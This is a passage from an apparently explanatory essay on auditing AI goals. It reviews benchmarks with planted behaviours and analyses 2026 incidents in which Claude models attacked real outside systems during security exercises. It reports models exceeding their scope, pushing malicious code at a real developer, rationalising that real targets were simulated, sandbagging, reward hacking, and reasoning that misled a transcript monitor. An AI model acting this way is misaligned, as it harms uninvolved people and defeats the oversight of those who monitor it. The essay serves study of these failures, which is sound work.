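A success rate on planted behaviours can't be used as an estimate for learned goals, because it could be too high or too low. The ranking of tools may not carry over either, since it changed with the training method both in AuditBench and in experiments by Szablewski and colleagues. A tool that finds a behaviour planted in many different ways deserves more trust than one that finds many behaviours planted in the same way.

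### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison has to test black-box methods properly, because if a model would have explained itself when asked, finding the same explanation through its activations doesn't show that internal access was necessary. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* with 720 small models that used a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. They trained some models to explain the real rule, some to explain a false one, and some to give no explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one tool's output, and had to predict others.

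Reading the explanations worked at least as well as any white-box tool when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. A fair test of white-box tools also requires letting the investigator choose what to read with them.

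A fair comparison also requires that the models actually show their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of answers to prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. A tool tested on the other six could be marked down for missing a behaviour that was barely present.

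Investigators should not get clues that a real audit would lack. Szablewski and colleagues' best results generally came from comparing a model with the version before the behaviour was planted, but for a learned goal there may be no such version. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had stricter rules. Its auditors could not compare the suspect models with one another or try to work out which original model each came from, but they could use one weaker model they knew was benign.

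Above all, the test needs benign models and a rule that the investigator must commit to an answer, which could be "nothing found". Benign models can also appear to have a planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that models without a planted loyalty also produced loyal-looking answers, which made it harder to identify the models that had one.

Shenoy and colleagues' add-on shows how much false alarms matter. It led Taylor and colleagues' two underperforming models to report deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but models that didn't do this reported it in 15.8%. Suppose that one model in ten deliberately underperforms. After one answer reporting it, the probability that the model really does so is

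$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 19\%$$

Asking a model again helps less than it seems to, because a model that gives one false report may keep giving them. The comparison models had other planted behaviours, so the rate could be different for truly benign models.

In a test of goal inference, the investigator should also have to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried yet. Researchers can score those predictions by running the model, without knowing its goal, so they could use the same test on models with no planted behaviour.

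## Inferring motives after a real incident

In 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that their instructions described as simulated and offline. A configuration error had given the exercises an internet connection, and Anthropic had to infer why the models used it as they did. Unlike in a test with a planted goal, nobody could tell the investigators whether they were right.

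Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over six weeks. On 30 July, according to the news site Forkast, the company called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had regularly written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed they believed it. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The full investigation, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), withdrew the first account in September. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

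The assessment covers four incidents, each with a different model. Of these, Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company, and its run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. It correctly recognised that the company's network was simulated, but it kept calling its surroundings a simulation after it had reached the real internet.

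### Four explanations of the same acts

Mythos 5 may have made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the truth. Its reasoning may have been biased, so that it could recognise a real system but interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. It may have been indifferent to harm and would have done the same whatever it believed. Or it may have had a further goal, such as gaining access to outside systems, that the exercise happened to serve.

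All four explanations fit what the model did, and a model could be both biased and indifferent. To tell them apart, an investigator needs situations where they predict different results.

| Explanation | The same evidence, shown without the task | Stronger evidence that the systems are real | A chance to drop the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Still looks simulated | The model changes its mind and stops | Takes it if the task looks impossible |
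| Biased reasoning | Looks real | The model finds new excuses until none are left | Takes it if giving up costs nothing |
| Indifference to harm | Could look either way | The model may change its mind but carries on | Takes it if giving up costs nothing |
| Further goal | Could look either way | The model carries on if the goal needs real systems | Finds a reason to continue |

### Reading the evidence in and out of context

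To test the first column, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output that the model received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in its written reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether the output was real in the other 27%.

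The model evidently had the ability to recognise a real system. The gap doesn't by itself show bias, though, because the context included a relevant fact: the instructions said that there was no internet access. Suppose that this justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that a certain output was ten times as likely to come from a real system. After seeing it, a perfectly fair reasoner would still put the odds at 99 to 10 in favour of a simulation. But after three independent outputs like that, the odds would be

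$$\frac{10^3}{99} \approx 10$$

or about 10 to 1 in favour of reality. The outputs weren't fully independent, since an elaborate simulation could fake many of them together. Even so, it is hard to see how a fair reasoner could receive so many and hardly move.

Training may have made the mistake more likely. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model might learn to guess that it is in one when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model correctly judged that nothing was real and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts.

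Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to the plan that led to the break-in, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15%, and it later fell almost to zero. Twice during the run, a summary replaced the long record of the model's work. After the second summary, the share jumped to about 40%. The outside world had not changed, so the jump suggests the model's own accumulated text had been shaping its answers.

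The model's answers also depended on other details of the questioning. When researchers described their question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers that admitted possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Sometimes the model gave a probability of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. When two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of a belief, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

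### Rerunning the transcript with different evidence

Anthropic used resampling to find out what affected the model's actions. In this method, researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, edit the text before the cut, and run the model many times from that point. Resampling resembles activation patching, except that researchers change the model's input text instead of its internal activations.

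The researchers chose two points in the incident, one while Mythos 5 was exploring which systems it could reach and one just before it committed to its plan. In some runs they added signs that the systems were real, and in others signs that they were fake. At the second point, signs that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it then acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. At the first point, the model acted outside the exercise in 74% to 89% of runs, whatever the evidence.

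If the model had only been sincerely mistaken, it should have held back more often. However, a model can write that a target might be real without believing that it is. A model that raised its estimate that the target was real from 1% to 20% could count towards the 88% and still think a simulation much more likely. It would also be accepting a 20% chance of attacking strangers. The result is therefore better evidence that the model was reckless than that it secretly knew the target was real.

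The researchers then added one line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these runs, Mythos 5 never continued its original plan, which counts against complete indifference. In 22% of them, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. We would expect that from a model that wants to finish its task and avoids real victims only when it has no excuse left. But explicitly denying that the system was part of an exercise might also have hinted that it was off limits.

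For another model, Claude Opus 4.7, resampling could separate the effect of evidence that a target was real from the effect of being told that access was forbidden. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had authorisation. Adding a record that showed the company was years old barely changed the share of runs that engaged the company, which went from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and nearly all of those runs only read data. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 acted similarly but seemingly for different reasons, which a list of their actions would not have shown.

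How recently Mythos 5 had read a warning also mattered. When researchers reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% if three turns had passed. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started, which is closer to a habit than to a goal. Resampling can exaggerate this effect because every rerun starts from a transcript in which the model has already begun to misbehave.

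### What the activations added

Anthropic used two white-box tools to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words, and the template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text.

When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the template lens showed raised scores for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model hadn't written any such words. Similarly, of 234 actions in which the model explicitly referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) had NLA descriptions indicating that something was real, although the nearby text didn't raise the possibility. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the NLA described a real one.

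"Real" is ambiguous here. A description of a real payment page might mean only that the page had loaded properly instead of showing an error. A useful control would be to run the NLA on fully simulated exercises and count how often it described things as real.

The NLA also produced descriptions of rationalisation. Anthropic examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had told questioners that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), at least three of five NLA samples repeatedly described the model as doing something like building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that these descriptions might simply reflect the text, since the model was writing an argument that it could continue.

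A better comparison came from an unreleased research model that had also attacked outside systems. In 210 answers, this model said that it would not proceed against real targets but then carried on with its task. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of them. It gave none in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. That is the right control, but it may have been a small one. If it consisted of the 15 answers to the same question in which the model did not carry on, and rationalisation were equally common in both groups, the chance of finding none would be

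$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 48\%$$

Anthropic calls the white-box results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. NLAs can confabulate, the template lens scores single words, and the results depend on details of how researchers use the tools. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools on a concept as meaningful evidence that the concept was in the activations. But the assessment describes no experiment in which researchers altered the representation of "this is real" and observed how the model's behavior changed, so the results show at most that doubt could be decoded from the activations.

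Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions more, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Researchers know some of the ways in which written reasoning fails, and they could compare it with what the model did and with how it read the same evidence elsewhere. They know much less about how often an NLA wrongly describes a model as rationalising. Still, the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July, and it also misled one of the company's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was removed.

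White-box evidence also appears in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had already concluded from interpretability evidence that the model was aware its reckless acts were transgressive as it carried them out. This counts against the model having thought that everything it did was allowed. It is weaker evidence about motive, since a model might knowingly break a rule to finish its task or to reach some other goal.

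### The same model in a second incident

A separate incident occurred in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project.

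Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation, starting from an editable summary of the model's earlier work. They inserted up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

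In the other incident, Anthropic's one-line statement had been enough to stop the original plan. The results may differ because that line was in the last output the model had read, whereas AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary followed by up to 50 turns of simulation. The clarifications may have lost their effect over those turns, as Anthropic's reminders about scope did.

The researchers also asked models whether the maintainer was real, and judged 15 kinds of argument in the answers clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was staged, although many human developers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as evidence of a simulation.

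Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues take this as evidence of motivated reasoning. But some of the imbalance was to be expected, because the maintainer was real and invalid arguments would tend to support the false conclusion. Their comparison between models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. A stronger test would reverse the incentive, with a task that the model could complete only if the target were real. If the invalid arguments then supported the conclusion that the target was real, their direction would clearly depend on what the task requires.

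AISI's team thinks the motive behind the biased reasoning was probably to complete the assigned task, but says this is difficult to analyse. The team also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5 didn't try, its written reasoning mainly cited a practical obstacle, whereas newer Claude models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

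The two organisations disagree about why the newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. These scores also came from simulated tests, so the extra training could have affected how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

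### The claim that no further goal is present

Anthropic found no evidence in the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to evade oversight. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models kept trying to solve their exercises throughout. Even Mythos 5's search for money was a subgoal, meant to pay for something its plan required.

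A model that wanted outside access for some other purpose should also have been reluctant to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, responsible for the fourth incident, accidentally made its task impossible and then tried eight times to abandon it, but the command didn't work. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a way to give up without a penalty, and the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. This is good evidence against a further goal in those two models. The assessment doesn't describe the same test for Mythos 5, where it would be most useful.

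"The assigned task" could also cover two goals. Mythos 5 might have wanted to complete the exercise, or it might have wanted the score it expected for completing it. Both goals predict the same acts here, just as seeking the cheese and seeking the corner did in the training mazes. The second is plausible because Anthropic suspects that models try to escape their restricted environments mainly because training accidentally rewards cheating. In a simplified simulation of another company's incident, a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. An investigator could replay the Mythos 5 transcript with a message that the scoring system had failed and no result would count, since a model that cared only about the score would then have no reason to continue.

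Finding no further goal in a few transcripts doesn't show that none exists, and Anthropic's earlier checks had missed serious problems. Its audit before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a review by several teams before internal use found no coherent misaligned goals in that model. The same review missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only when staff were already using the model.

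Anthropic makes its broader case in risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. One of its main claims is that there is very unlikely to be severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, meaning not confined to particular contexts.

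Four arguments support that claim. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and Anthropic's knowledge of how it trained these models each make it somewhat unlikely. The conclusion is stronger than any one of these arguments can support, so it depends on their being at least partly independent. If earlier models only seemed safe because they recognised tests, the current ones could be doing the same, and both arguments would fail. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may be aware of tests more often than it believes.

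For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the company argues that the expected harm is low, rather than that such misalignment is very unlikely. A goal like "seek the corner, except in tests" would be an example.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had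 left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument and did not examine the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR has separately agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

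Limited capability is a reason to expect less harm from a model, whatever its goals are. A model that had the goal of causing a catastrophe but couldn't achieve it would get the same rating as one without that goal. If the next model is more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic will be weaker, even if the model's goals are the same.
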